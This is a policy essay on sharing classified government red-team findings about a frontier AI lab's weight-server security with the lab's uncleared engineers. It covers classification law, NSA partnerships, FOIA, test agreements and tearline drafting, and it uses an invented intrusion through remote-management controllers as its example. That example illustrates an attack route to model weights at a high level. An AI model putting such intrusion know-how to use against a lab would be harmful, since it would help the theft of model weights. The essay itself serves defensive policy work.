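# Sharing classified red-team findings with a private AI developer's uncleared security staff

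## What a classified red-team finding contains and who is barred from reading it

In red teaming, authorised testers check security by trying to break in as an attacker would, then report how far they got and how. Many companies hire private firms to do this. Governments also run red teams, and an intelligence agency can use secret tools and knowledge of foreign spies that a private firm is unlikely to have.

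Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models ("labs" for short), could clearly use that help. A lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. In *After Mythos*, a May 2026 policy memo, Rosen and Covino judged that most frontier companies are currently vulnerable to highly capable state and criminal attackers.

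A red-team finding describes a weakness that testers demonstrated by acting as attackers, and includes the evidence for it. If the testers relied on secret capabilities, the written finding will usually be classified, meaning the government has formally marked it as information whose disclosure would harm national security. Most of the people who could fix the weakness are then not allowed to read the finding.

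### Levels, clearances and need to know

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defines three levels of U.S. classification by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure. The expected harm is damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The level belongs to the information itself, so an engineer who copies a Secret sentence into an email makes the email Secret. Officials call this derivative classification, and it matters a good deal for repair work because engineers rely on emails, work orders and conversations to fix a flaw.

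To read a classified document, a person needs a personnel clearance, which is the government's decision that they may receive classified information up to a stated level. The government grants clearances only after a background investigation and, with narrow exceptions, only to US citizens. The person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that they require the particular information for their work. Under the order, that work must perform or assist a governmental function. Seniority does not establish a need to know, so a lab's head of security may hold a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to see a given report on the lab's own network.

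Agencies often classify a fact because of how they learned it. If only a handful of people in a foreign spy service knew that it was interested in a certain kind of server, publishing that seemingly harmless fact would point to an informant among them or to a tapped line. Intelligence officers speak of protecting "sources and methods", meaning the people, access and techniques through which an agency learns things. They keep the most sensitive of this information in separate compartments, which a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to.

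The testers' tools and techniques, their tradecraft, also need protection because the same agency may use them against foreign targets. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, drawing on New York Times reporting of August 2026, describes such double use of a commercial tool. It reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) has used a version of Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If a secret technique serves both purposes, explaining it to the defenders whose systems it tests puts its use against foreign targets at risk.

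Under the 2009 order, an agency can declassify information when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for protection. A bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require each intelligence agency to notify Congress when it does so. But declassification removes all the protection that classification provides, and no agency will lightly declassify a tool it still uses.

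### The five components of a finding

In this invented case, a government red team tests a lab's defences with the lab's consent. The testers use a secret tool to reach the servers that hold the model weights through their remote-management system, the separate controls administrators use to start, update and repair machines from a distance. They chose this route because their agency had learned that a foreign intelligence service favours it. Fixing the weakness will take twelve of the lab's engineers, of whom two hold clearances and five are not US citizens.

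The testers' report on this contains five kinds of information.

| Component | In the invented case | Use to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness | The remote-management system gives control of the servers to someone who should not have it | They cannot plan a repair without it |
| Its consequence | An intruder could copy the model weights | Managers can judge how much cost and disruption the repair is worth |
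| The route taken | Through the remote-management system, and not through employees' ordinary accounts | They learn where to put barriers and what to watch |
| The tool or technique | A secret program that let the testers in | Little for the repair; some for finding out whether anyone else has broken in the same way |
| The intelligence behind the choice of route | A foreign service favours remote-management systems | None for the repair; it bears on how fast to act |

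The weakness, the consequence and the route are facts about the lab's own network, which its engineers built or bought, and with enough time and luck they might have found all three themselves. The tool and the intelligence show what the government can do and what it knows, so they are mainly what needs to be kept secret, and the lab can often do without them. An engineer who knows only that an outsider can take over the servers through the remote-management system can reduce the number of machines able to reach that system, require stronger proof of identity from its users, replace it, or set alarms on it. Several of those measures would hinder attackers whose tools the testers have never seen.

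The weakness cannot always be separated from the tool, probably most often because the route the testers took reveals the tool. Suppose the remote-management system is a commercial product that the lab has set up correctly, and the testers got in through a flaw in it known only to their agency. Telling the engineers the route then tells them that the product has such a flaw and roughly where it is. A good engineer will look for it or call the manufacturer. Once the manufacturer issues a fix to all its customers, including foreign ones, the agency has lost its tool.

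Now suppose the lab had left the system open through a mistake in its own settings. The same sentence to the engineers would reveal nothing about the government, because any competent intruder could have come in that way. How much a route reveals depends on how many different tools could have taken the testers along it. Naming the route exposes none of them if there are dozens, but comes close to naming the tool if there is only one.

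Intelligence can also leak less obviously, through what an official chooses to emphasize. Any large company has a long list of known weaknesses that it means to deal with eventually. If a government official presses it to deal with one of them by Friday, the staff will wonder why that one, and some will guess correctly. If any of them work for the foreign intelligence service, the service will learn that the Americans have some view into its plans, even though nobody has disclosed any classified text.

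Defenders sometimes also need more than the weakness, its consequence and the route. Engineers may have to search old records for the traces that a particular kind of tool leaves, to establish whether a real intruder has already used the same way in. An executive whom officials ask to take the weight servers out of service for a week may reasonably want to know whether the threat is live or theoretical. The five-part division is therefore a good working rule for most findings but a poor one for those that depend on a single secret flaw.

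### Who could read the invented finding

Ten of the twelve engineers have no clearance and may not read the classified report. Five of the ten are US citizens, and the government could in principle investigate and clear them if it had a reason to and enough time. The other five are not citizens, so they are not eligible for an ordinary clearance.

The two engineers with clearances may be hardly better off. If they hold Secret clearances and the report is Top Secret, they cannot read it. If the passage about the foreign service is in a compartment, they need separate admission to read it. The agency may also decide that only one of them has a need to know. Even if both read the whole report, derivative classification means that what they read stays classified when they restate it, so they may not put it into a work order or use it to explain to an uncleared colleague why this repair has to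 come before the others. The other ten staff would have to help fix the problem without being told what it was.

### What the US government has offered the labs

The main presidential instruction on the subject is *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. Section 4(c) gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint AI red-team exercises, help vetting personnel, joint security research, better physical and cyber protection for data centres, and technical support of the kind defence contractors receive.

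Because section 4(c) uses the words "willing" and "may", no lab has to take part and no agency has to offer any particular item on the list. The memorandum's closing provisions also create no right enforceable in court, so a lab cannot use section 4(c) to demand a finding about its own servers. The section does not cover how the results of a joint exercise would reach uncleared staff. Help with vetting might make this easier, but a background check is not a clearance, and section 4(c) contains no promise of clearances.

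The memorandum also does not define "joint AI red-team exercise". In the AI industry the phrase often means trying to coax a model into harmful behaviour, rather than trying to break into the company that made it. The memorandum's definition of AI security covers servers, storage and networks as well as models, so a test like the invented one would fit, but officials could equally satisfy the section with exercises that test only a model's behaviour.

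Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees the partnerships as one side of a bargain. In his half of *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a joint commentary with Horowitz, he contrasts the inducements (contracts, shared threat intelligence, joint research) with the penalty, the loss of contracts. Under section 3(b) of the memorandum, agencies must, as far as the law permits, end their contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. They may grant waivers of up to a year, on grounds that include testing arrangements and threat-intelligence sharing. An agency could thus keep a security-testing contract with a lab that had fallen out with the administration, but only for a limited time and with a written report to the White House.

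The NSA takes part in these partnerships through its AI Security Center. The agency intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, so it has both the tools and the intelligence that a test like the invented one requires. General Paul Nakasone, then its director, announced the centre in 2023, and the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* reported his promise that it would work closely with American industry. Congress later established the centre in law. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, available in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, gives it the functions of developing guidance against attempts to manipulate AI systems or extract information about them, and promoting secure AI use in national security systems and among defence contractors. The section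 does not list protecting commercial labs from theft, though the director could add it.

By November 2026 the agency had renamed the centre without explanation, and its web page is now headed NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The mission statement at the top still refers to national security systems and defence contractors, but further down the agency describes a goal of defending the nation's "super intelligence" by collaborating with industry and others. It is hard to tell how far that collaboration extends to the labs. In May, Rosen and Covino were still recommending that the centre extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers, which suggests that it had not fully done so by then.

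Both intelligence committees in Congress want the centre to do more. The Senate Intelligence Committee explained in August 2026 that section 701 of the Senate bill would have the centre run a three-year pilot programme for sharing intelligence and threat information with frontier developers. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) had passed its own version in July, which would "codify and expand" the centre's role. These were committee bills, and the pilot would still leave open what an uncleared engineer could receive.

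On 8 December 2026 the NSA made its most direct public statement so far about the AI labs. It told Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the labs on a collective defence. In the passages reporters quoted, the agency did not name any lab or describe any test.

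The NSA's statement appeared to answer reports that the agency was weighing sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that labs had paused such work under its pressure, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026). The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down, but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that it did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their research. A lab that is thinking of letting NSA testers into its network has to consider that the agency offering protection also has its own interests in what the lab builds and studies.

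### A classified annex beside an unclassified guide

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (AGORA, 2025), introduced in the House in June 2025 as H.R. 3919, would have the NSA's centre write an "AI Security Playbook" on defending the most dangerous AI technologies from theft by foreign states and other well-resourced attackers. "Detailed methodologies and intelligence assessments" could go into a classified annex. An unclassified portion would contain general guidelines and best practices suitable for the private sector.

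This puts the boundary in much the same place as the five-part division, with methods and intelligence on the secret side. The unclassified material, however, is general. A playbook might usefully advise every lab to guard its remote-management systems, but a lab would not learn from it that its own system was open. The drafters did provide for an unclassified version of the final report to Congress for "relevant individuals", separate from a version for the public. The twelve engineers would need something similar, unclassified but with a restricted readership, because the weakness in their servers should not be made public.

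The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act has not become law. PolicySoup's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a bill-tracking page, still listed it as before the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026. Senator Todd Young introduced a similar bill, also with an optional classified annex, in November 2025. As of June 2026, congress.wiki's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) listed no further progress on that bill. The page also includes a warning that small companies, independent researchers and some technology workers might never see the classified guidance and so could not fully protect themselves.

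Congress did enact a provision covering some of the same ground, but without the two-part design. Section 6601 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the director is to share the guidance with whichever agencies, researchers and companies he considers appropriate, "at unclassified or classified levels". That wording would let him put the most useful parts in a document that ten of the twelve engineers are not allowed to open.

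### What is not public

There is no public account of a US agency testing a frontier lab's own defences with classified tools and then passing the results to its staff, though such tests may have happened. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, spoke in August 2026 of many conversations with frontier companies, but he did not identify them or disclose whether any had given the agency an unreleased model, Defense One reported. The classified tests that the White House ordered in June measure how good a model is at hacking, not how well its maker guards it. NSPM-11 also provided for a classified annex, due in early September. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* noted that the annex's contents are not public. There is also no public count of how many security engineers at the labs hold clearances.

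Most of the available evidence on sharing secret findings with people who lack clearances comes from telecommunications, electricity, banking and defence contracting, where governments have been sharing classified warnings with private companies for much longer than they have in AI.

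## Settling ownership, classification and government use before the test

When the hypothetical test ends, the agency has a report on how to reach the lab's model weights, and the lab has server records that may show how the agency's secret tool works. Before the test, while the lab can still refuse to take part, the two sides should decide who may do what with this sensitive material.

### When the government can classify information

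The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows information to be classified only if it meets four conditions. An official with authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories. The official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

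The order's categories give a frontier lab little protection against classification. They include intelligence methods, cryptology, and "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that relate to national security, so an official could fit almost any serious weakness in the servers that hold the weights into one of them. If a foreign state wants those weights, the official could also easily argue that disclosing the weakness would damage national security. Most of a private company's protection therefore comes from the ownership condition. The order repeats that condition in its definition of "information", which excludes knowledge that a company produced for itself and still controls.

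"Control" is the least certain word in the condition. The White House order of 1995 defined it as the power to regulate access to information, held by the agency that originated the information or by that agency's successor. Under that definition, an agency could not control something a company had originated. The 2009 order, which revoked the earlier one, does not define the word. A government lawyer could now argue that an agency controls any information that a company has given it a say over.

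The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If they seriously doubt that something needs to be classified, they must leave it unclassified. But a lab could not sue over a breach of these rules, because the order creates no right that a private party can enforce.

### The lab's facts, the testers' report and the logs

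The lab's network diagrams, settings and list of known weaknesses existed before the agency arrived, and the lab still owns them. Giving the testers a copy does not change the status of the original, although the agency may classify its own analysis of the copy.

The testers' report belongs to the government because agency employees produce it or a contractor produces it for the agency. This is true even though the lab consented to the test and the report is about the lab's property. As a result, the statement that the remote-management system is open to outsiders can be secret in the report but unclassified in the notebook of an engineer who noticed the problem a month earlier. If that engineer then read the report, they might struggle to prove they had noticed the problem first. A dated list of known weaknesses, filed before the test, would help.

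The logs are the hardest of the three. The lab's machines recorded them for the lab's purposes, so on the most natural reading they belong to the lab. But they may contain commands, file names and timings that would let a good analyst work out how the secret program operates. The agency could argue that its own tool produced those entries. It could also cite a rule that lets officials classify a collection of harmless items if together they reveal something new, though the ownership condition presumably still applies to the collection. Since the order leaves this unresolved, the lab and the agency should settle it in an agreement.

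A clause meant to protect the logs can support the argument that the government controls them, and can therefore classify them, if it lets the agency decide who reads them. The lab would do better to keep that decision and agree in the contract to restrict the logs for a fixed period. Even then, if the lab's alarms work properly, its uncleared monitoring staff may see the secret program operating during the test. An agency that cannot accept this should use a less sensitive program.

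Under the order, a government contractor's employee who originates information that seems to need classification must protect it and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. If a lab has government contracts, the test agreement should therefore state whether the lab is acting as a contractor or only as the owner of the servers.

### Private information that the government can still restrict

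Two older laws apply to information that the government neither owns nor produced. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category called Restricted Data for information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to generate energy. The definition does not depend on who produced the data, so lawyers call such data "born secret". The 2009 order leaves this category entirely to the Act.

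In 1979 the government used the Act to obtain a court order barring the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The author had pieced it together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows such control over private work.

The other law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, applies to patent applications. If the head of a defence agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret, even if the government has no ownership interest in it. The order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation.

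Neither law would apply to the open remote-management system. The Restricted Data rules could apply if the agency also tested what information about nuclear weapons the lab's models could produce, and the lab could receive a secrecy order if it tried to patent a defence it built after the test.

### The encryption weaknesses of late 2026

A much harder case arose when AI companies found something the government wanted to keep secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses promptly and have since consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

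VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that at least three labs, the third being Google, had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress in this area. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal it. VandeHei did not know whether all of them had complied, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026).

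The labs' results would easily meet three of the four conditions for classification. Cryptology is on the list of subjects that can be classified, disclosure could clearly damage national security, and the government has officials with the authority to decide. The order bars classifying basic scientific research only if the research is not clearly related to national security. The obstacle is the fourth condition, ownership. The labs found the weaknesses themselves, so unless they were working under a government contract, the government neither owned nor produced the results. That may be why officials asked for a pause instead of ordering one.

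The NSA is reportedly considering rules that would give it more control over AI companies' cryptographic findings. They include security clearances, which come with non-disclosure agreements, for people doing sensitive cryptographic work at these companies. The NSA would also get a first look at significant code-breaking results, which could be a step towards controlling them. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might be unable to read their own work once officials had classified it. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

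Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts a large government role. He said on a podcast that who sees such work, and when, is a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects controls to fail because foreign companies will do the same research. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that other experts and large companies also object because they think controls would harm national security. Soghoian is probably right about the long run, since nobody can own a mathematical fact, but a delay of some months could still be worthwhile if defenders use it to replace the weak encryption.

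The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing technology down, but the denial left open whether it had asked for a pause. In the same statement, carried by The Straits Times, the agency said its help allows companies to develop their technology "at full speed with confidence".

A lab that reports its own discovery to an agency keeps the discovery, but the agency's assessment of it is a government product that the agency can classify. If the lab finds a weakness in its own servers and asks the NSA how serious it is, the lab's uncleared engineers may not be allowed to read the reply.

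A similar arrangement already applies to the models themselves. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), agencies assess models' hacking abilities through a classified process and share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out and may never learn the result. In a June letter to two White House officials, Senator Budd's office (2026) read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments.

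### What agencies may do with a finding

No general rule stops an agency from passing a finding about a private company to another agency, and sometimes the lab will want it to. The June 2026 order set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs with AI companies and infrastructure operators. If the weakness is in a commercial product, the clearinghouse could get it fixed for everyone. But circulating a weakness that comes from the lab's own settings only means more people know how to reach the weights.

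A finding can also become evidence against the lab. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated poor data security as an unfair or deceptive practice, and the Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity to the government. A lab that had certified its servers as secure under a federal contract could face such a case if an official report showed otherwise. The lab may also have a duty to disclose the finding to regulators or customers.

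Informal pressure may worry a lab more. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. An agency that has just broken into the servers that hold a lab's weights might reasonably ask the lab to delay a release until it has fixed them. The delay could be the right decision, but a lab that fears one has a reason to decline the test.

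### Requests for public release

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask an agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The first of the nine exemptions covers properly classified information. This exemption protects the full report while it stays classified, but not the unclassified version that the engineers need.

Agencies once withheld unclassified security assessments under the Freedom of Information Act's second exemption, but in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) the Supreme Court limited it to personnel matters. The third exemption covers information that another law keeps secret. A 1959 law shields the NSA's activities very broadly, which should protect an unclassified summary in the agency's own files. Protection is less certain for a copy that has moved to a civilian department. The seventh exemption covers records compiled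 for law enforcement, which hardly describes a test the lab agreed to.

Companies usually rely on the Freedom of Information Act's fourth exemption, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that "confidential" covers at least information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. But the exemption applies only to information the agency obtained from someone outside the government. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in Bloomberg's suit against the Federal Reserve that details of the Fed's own emergency loans did not qualify. A weakness that government testers discovered may not qualify either, for a similar reason. The lab's diagrams should qualify, and so perhaps should any passage of the report that would reveal them.

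The Trade Secrets Act comes closer to covering red-team findings. Under the Act, federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets or operations without legal authority, whether they got the information from the company or through their own examinations. However, the Freedom of Information Act provides that authority if none of its exemptions applies. The Trade Secrets Act also allows authorised sharing between agencies.

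### Protection for what the lab sends in

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information is a legal status for security information that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security. Congress created it in 2002 to persuade companies to report weaknesses. Agencies may not release the information under disclosure laws. They also may not use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, but they may use it to investigate crimes.

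This status has two drawbacks for a lab. The law defines critical infrastructure by the harm to the country if the system stopped working, but copying model weights does not stop the servers. The status also protects only information the company submits, not information that agencies obtain by other means, such as a test.

The broader Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", which include security vulnerabilities, so a lab can use it to report one in its own servers. Agencies must withhold what the lab shares from public release, and they may not use it to regulate the lab's lawful activities or bring enforcement action over them. They may still use it to prosecute certain crimes and to inform general cybersecurity rules. The Act also shields companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its procedures.

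The Act's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* section in the U.S. Code calls for procedures to share classified indicators with cleared recipients, and to share what officials can declassify with others. It does not entitle a company to any particular finding. A company that receives an indicator must respect lawful limits on its use, which would let an agency share an unclassified weakness with conditions attached.

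Like the 2002 status, the protections against release and enforcement cover only what the lab tells the government, not what the government finds out for itself. A lab could partly get around this limit by writing and submitting its own account of the weakness once it has an unclassified version to work from. The protections would probably cover that account, but they would not cover the testers' report.

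The Act's future is also uncertain. It first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since passed short extensions, but the Act has lapsed again between them. A stopgap in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

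The Trump administration wants to renew the cyber information-sharing law for several years, and business groups have asked for ten, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech. Paul is due to give up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate next year, which may make a longer renewal easier.

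The Act protects only information that a company shares while the Act is in force, and that protection continues after a lapse. A test planned for early 2027 could easily run past another expiry date. The lab should therefore write the Act's limits on use into its contract with the agency and record when it sends each item.

### Terms of the agreement

No agreement of this kind between a US intelligence agency and a lab is public. The closest official template is the June 2026 White House order's passage on early access to AI models, which calls for terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A test of the lab's own defences also needs terms on classification, timing and disputes.

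A **classification guide** lists which facts about a subject officials must classify, at what level and for how long. Agencies write them routinely, and the Federation of American Scientists counted more than two thousand in use when Obama signed the 2009 order. A senior official must personally approve each guide, so the lab cannot write its own, but it can withhold consent to the test until it sees an unclassified version. For the invented test, the guide and the contract together might provide the following.

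| Item | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The lab's diagrams, settings and earlier list of weaknesses | Unclassified, and the lab's property |
| A weakness caused by the lab's own settings, and its consequence | Unclassified, for named repair staff only |
| A flaw in a commercial product that its manufacturer does not know about | Secret until the agency decides whether to tell the manufacturer |
| The secret program | Top Secret |
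| The intelligence about the foreign service | Top Secret, in a compartment |
| Logs from the days of the test | The lab's property, restricted by contract for a year |

A flaw in the lab's commercial product is likely to cause the most argument. The lab will want a date by which the agency must decide, since until then its engineers may be running a product the government knows is unsafe. The classification guide also needs a rule for unexpected findings. The lab should ask that these stay unclassified, with restricted circulation, unless an official decides otherwise within a few days.

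The agreement should set a deadline for the releasable version of the findings. The 2009 order tells officials to produce an unclassified version, or one at the lowest possible level, "whenever practicable", but it sets no date. A sensible outer limit would be 30 days, the time the order allows for deciding whether to classify contractors' information. Because 30 days is too long to leave a path to the model's weights open, the agreement should also require a bare warning within a day or two.

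**Limits on use.** The agency should promise to use the finding only to improve the lab's security, and to get the lab's consent before passing it on, except in cases of crime or immediate danger. This promise binds only the agency that signs it, so the lab may want the Justice Department or its main regulator to sign too. An agency can't exempt itself from the Freedom of Information Act by contract, but it can agree to notify the lab of a request and to claim every exemption that applies.

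**Retention and destruction.** Federal records law restricts what agencies may destroy, so the agency may be unable to keep a promise to delete everything after the test. It is safer to limit what the testers take. They can prove that they reached the model weights by copying a dummy file placed beside the weights. The agreement can then require them to return or delete any passwords and network data they collected, and set a retention period for the report that complies with the records rules.

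Under the 2009 order, only someone with authorised access to classified information may formally challenge its classification. The ten uncleared engineers therefore cannot challenge the classification of a report on their own servers. The agreement should name at least one cleared employee whom the agency will allow to read the full report. That person could challenge a decision and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. But the implementing rules give agencies 60 days to make a first response, which is too long to leave a path to the model weights open. The agreement should therefore first send disagreements to a senior person on each side and require them to reach a settlement within days.

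The courts may be unable to help if the government breaks its promises to the lab. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent judges from deciding such a contract claim, they should grant relief to neither side. A lab in that position would have no remedy. It would be better off if both sides had chosen a cleared arbitrator before the test who could read the whole report.

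## Writing an unclassified version of the finding, the tearline

After the test, the agency has a classified report that ten of the lab's twelve engineers may not read. Intelligence agencies have long dealt with this problem by writing a tearline, a part of a report that can go to people who are not allowed to see the rest. The agency keeps back the most sensitive material so that readers can tear off the remainder, "literally or figuratively" (Aftergood, *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*, 2012). Congress endorsed the practice in 2004, when it told the president to issue guidelines for providing information in its most shareable form.

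### The rules for writing one

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set the detailed rules for tearlines in September 2012 in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, usually called Directive 209. The directive defines a tearline as a portion of a report that gives the report's substance "without identifying sensitive sources, methods, or other operational information". The tearline's facts and judgments must be consistent with the original report.

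A tearline can still be classified. The directive calls for looser limits on who may receive it and for a lower classification only "when possible". An agency could therefore comply by turning a Top Secret finding into a Secret tearline, which the ten engineers still couldn't read. The lab's agreement with the agency should specify an unclassified tearline.

The directive also lists eight kinds of information that writers may leave out. They include details that identify a source, anything a foreign government supplied on restrictive terms, material from the most tightly held compartments, and counterintelligence, which covers what foreign spies are doing. In the invented case, the agency could therefore omit all mention of the foreign service's interest in remote-management systems, and the developer would not learn why the finding is urgent.

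A companion rule, Directive 208, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, ranks five principles, starting with knowing what the reader needs, how soon, and at what classification. When similar information of similar credibility exists at several classification levels, writers should use the information at the lowest level. If the lab's own dated list of weaknesses already mentions the remote-management system, the agency can draw on that list instead of its secret report. The directive also requires a sanitized version to match the original in its facts, confidence levels, and language about probability.

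### Who writes it and how to ask

The agency that produced the report writes the tearline and approves its release. A requester may propose wording, but the agency must approve it. Each intelligence agency must name a contact for requests, and requesters must identify the intended use and readers. The agency should generally answer a routine request within seven days. It has 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to the country, including its critical infrastructure. It must give reasons for a refusal, which the requester can appeal to the head of the agency. Agency heads can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

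A lab can't rely on this procedure as it stands. ODNI wrote the request rules for intelligence agencies, so a company would need an agency such as the FBI to ask on its behalf. The rules also cover only intelligence reports and products, and an agency could argue that a red team's account of a consenting company's servers is neither. Even if the agency accepts that the rules apply, a successful friendly test doesn't alone show an imminent threat, so the seven-day limit is more likely to apply. Copying the directive's contact point, deadlines and appeal process into the test agreement would be simpler. A lab negotiating its own deadline could reasonably start by asking for seven days.

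Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ issued a second set of procedures, *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016). The procedures encourage but do not require agencies to declassify or sanitize threat indicators, or to use tearlines, so that the information reaches as many people as possible. The originating agency keeps the final decision on classification.

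Two of the programmes described in those procedures would suit a red-team test. In the Energy Department's programme for power companies, analysts produce the classified and tearline versions in parallel, so nobody has to start a declassification review once the classified report is finished. A Homeland Security centre gave other agencies a standing list of the information its readers most needed. A lab could give the testers a similar list before they begin.

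### One finding in three versions

A tearline about a weakness is good enough if a competent engineer who has not seen the classified report can use it to find the weakness, judge how urgent it is, and confirm that the repair worked. Neither directive contains this test, but it follows fairly directly from the principle of knowing the reader.

Suppose the classified report on the invented test includes the paragraph below. The controllers it mentions are small separate computers, one inside each server, that carry out remote-management commands.

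> TOP SECRET. On 9 March we connected from the lab's software-testing network to the remote-management controllers of its weight servers. Our program got past the controllers' login without a password, using a flaw in every version of their software issued before January. We copied a dummy file stored beside the weights, and no alarm went off. A source inside a foreign intelligence service reports that the service plans to break into AI companies through such controllers before July. We have moderate confidence in this report.

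The paragraph describes two faults. The lab's network settings let machines on the testing network reach the controllers, which they never need to do. The controllers also have a flaw in their login that only the agency knows about. A writer who wanted to help the engineers as much as possible might produce this full tearline:

> Testers reached the remote-management controllers of your weight servers from the software-testing network and copied a dummy file stored beside the weights. No alarm went off. Attackers can get past the login on controller software issued before January. We recommend installing the January version and blocking all connections except those from your two administration machines. We have moderate confidence that a foreign intelligence service plans to enter AI companies through such controllers before July.

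An engineer could use this version to close both faults, search for other machines running the old software, and explain to managers why the work can't wait. But no agency is likely to release it unclassified. A foreign service that obtained it could compare the old software with the January version, find the flaw, and use it against anyone who had not yet updated. The service would also repair its own controllers, and the agency would lose its program. From the mention of July, the service would learn that somebody had reported its plans.

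A more careful writer could leave out the login flaw, the foreign service and the date, and produce a working tearline:

> Testers reached the remote-management controllers of the servers that hold your model weights from the software-testing network, and could have copied the weights. No alarm went off. We have moderate confidence that capable attackers will try routes of this kind. Within seven days, block all connections to the controllers except from your two administration machines, and require more than a password to log in. To check the fix, try to connect from every other network, including the software-testing network. Each attempt should fail and set off an alarm.

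With this version, an engineer could find the faulty network rule, probably within hours, and remove it. The seven-day limit shows how urgent the fix is, and the last two sentences describe how to confirm it. The engineer would not learn that the login itself is broken, so an attacker who knew the flaw and took over one of the two administration machines could still get in. The engineer also could not search old records for signs that somebody had already used the flaw.

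A foreign intelligence service that obtained the working tearline would learn that the lab had separated its networks badly and that government testers had noticed. The password advice is standard and reveals little. The deadline is riskier because it suggests that the agency has a reason to hurry. The agency could avoid this by setting the same seven-day deadline for every finding that involves exposed model weights.

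The working tearline also follows the rule on confidence levels. It replaces "a foreign intelligence service" with "capable attackers", which is a broader claim. If the narrower claim is true, the broader one is too, so the writer can keep "moderate confidence" without exaggerating.

A nervous agency might send only a general tearline:

> Developers of advanced AI should review the security of remote-management systems on servers that hold model weights.

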